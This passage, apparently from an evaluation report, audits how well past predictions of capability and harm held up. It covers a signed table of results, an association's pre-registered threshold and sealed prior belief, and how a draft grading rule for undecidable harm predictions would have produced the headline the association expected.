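| Harm | 38 | 22 | 15 | 25 | +11 to +36 |

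Under the signed table, the headline is that predictions of capability leaned too low and predictions of harm had no clear lean. The association can correctly point out that more predictions of harm were too high than too low, and the report prints the counts. But the association agreed in advance that a gap that might be as small as 11 points would not support a verdict. It then opens its sealed statement, which says that after this result it should be 60% sure, down from 75%, that predictions of harm leaned too high.

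Of the 25 undecidable predictions of harm, 20 were warnings and five were reassurances. The draft rule would have graded the warnings as too high and the reassurances as about right, creating a gap of 36 points. One sentence about what governments had said in public would therefore have led to the headline the association expected, that predictions overestimated the damage.
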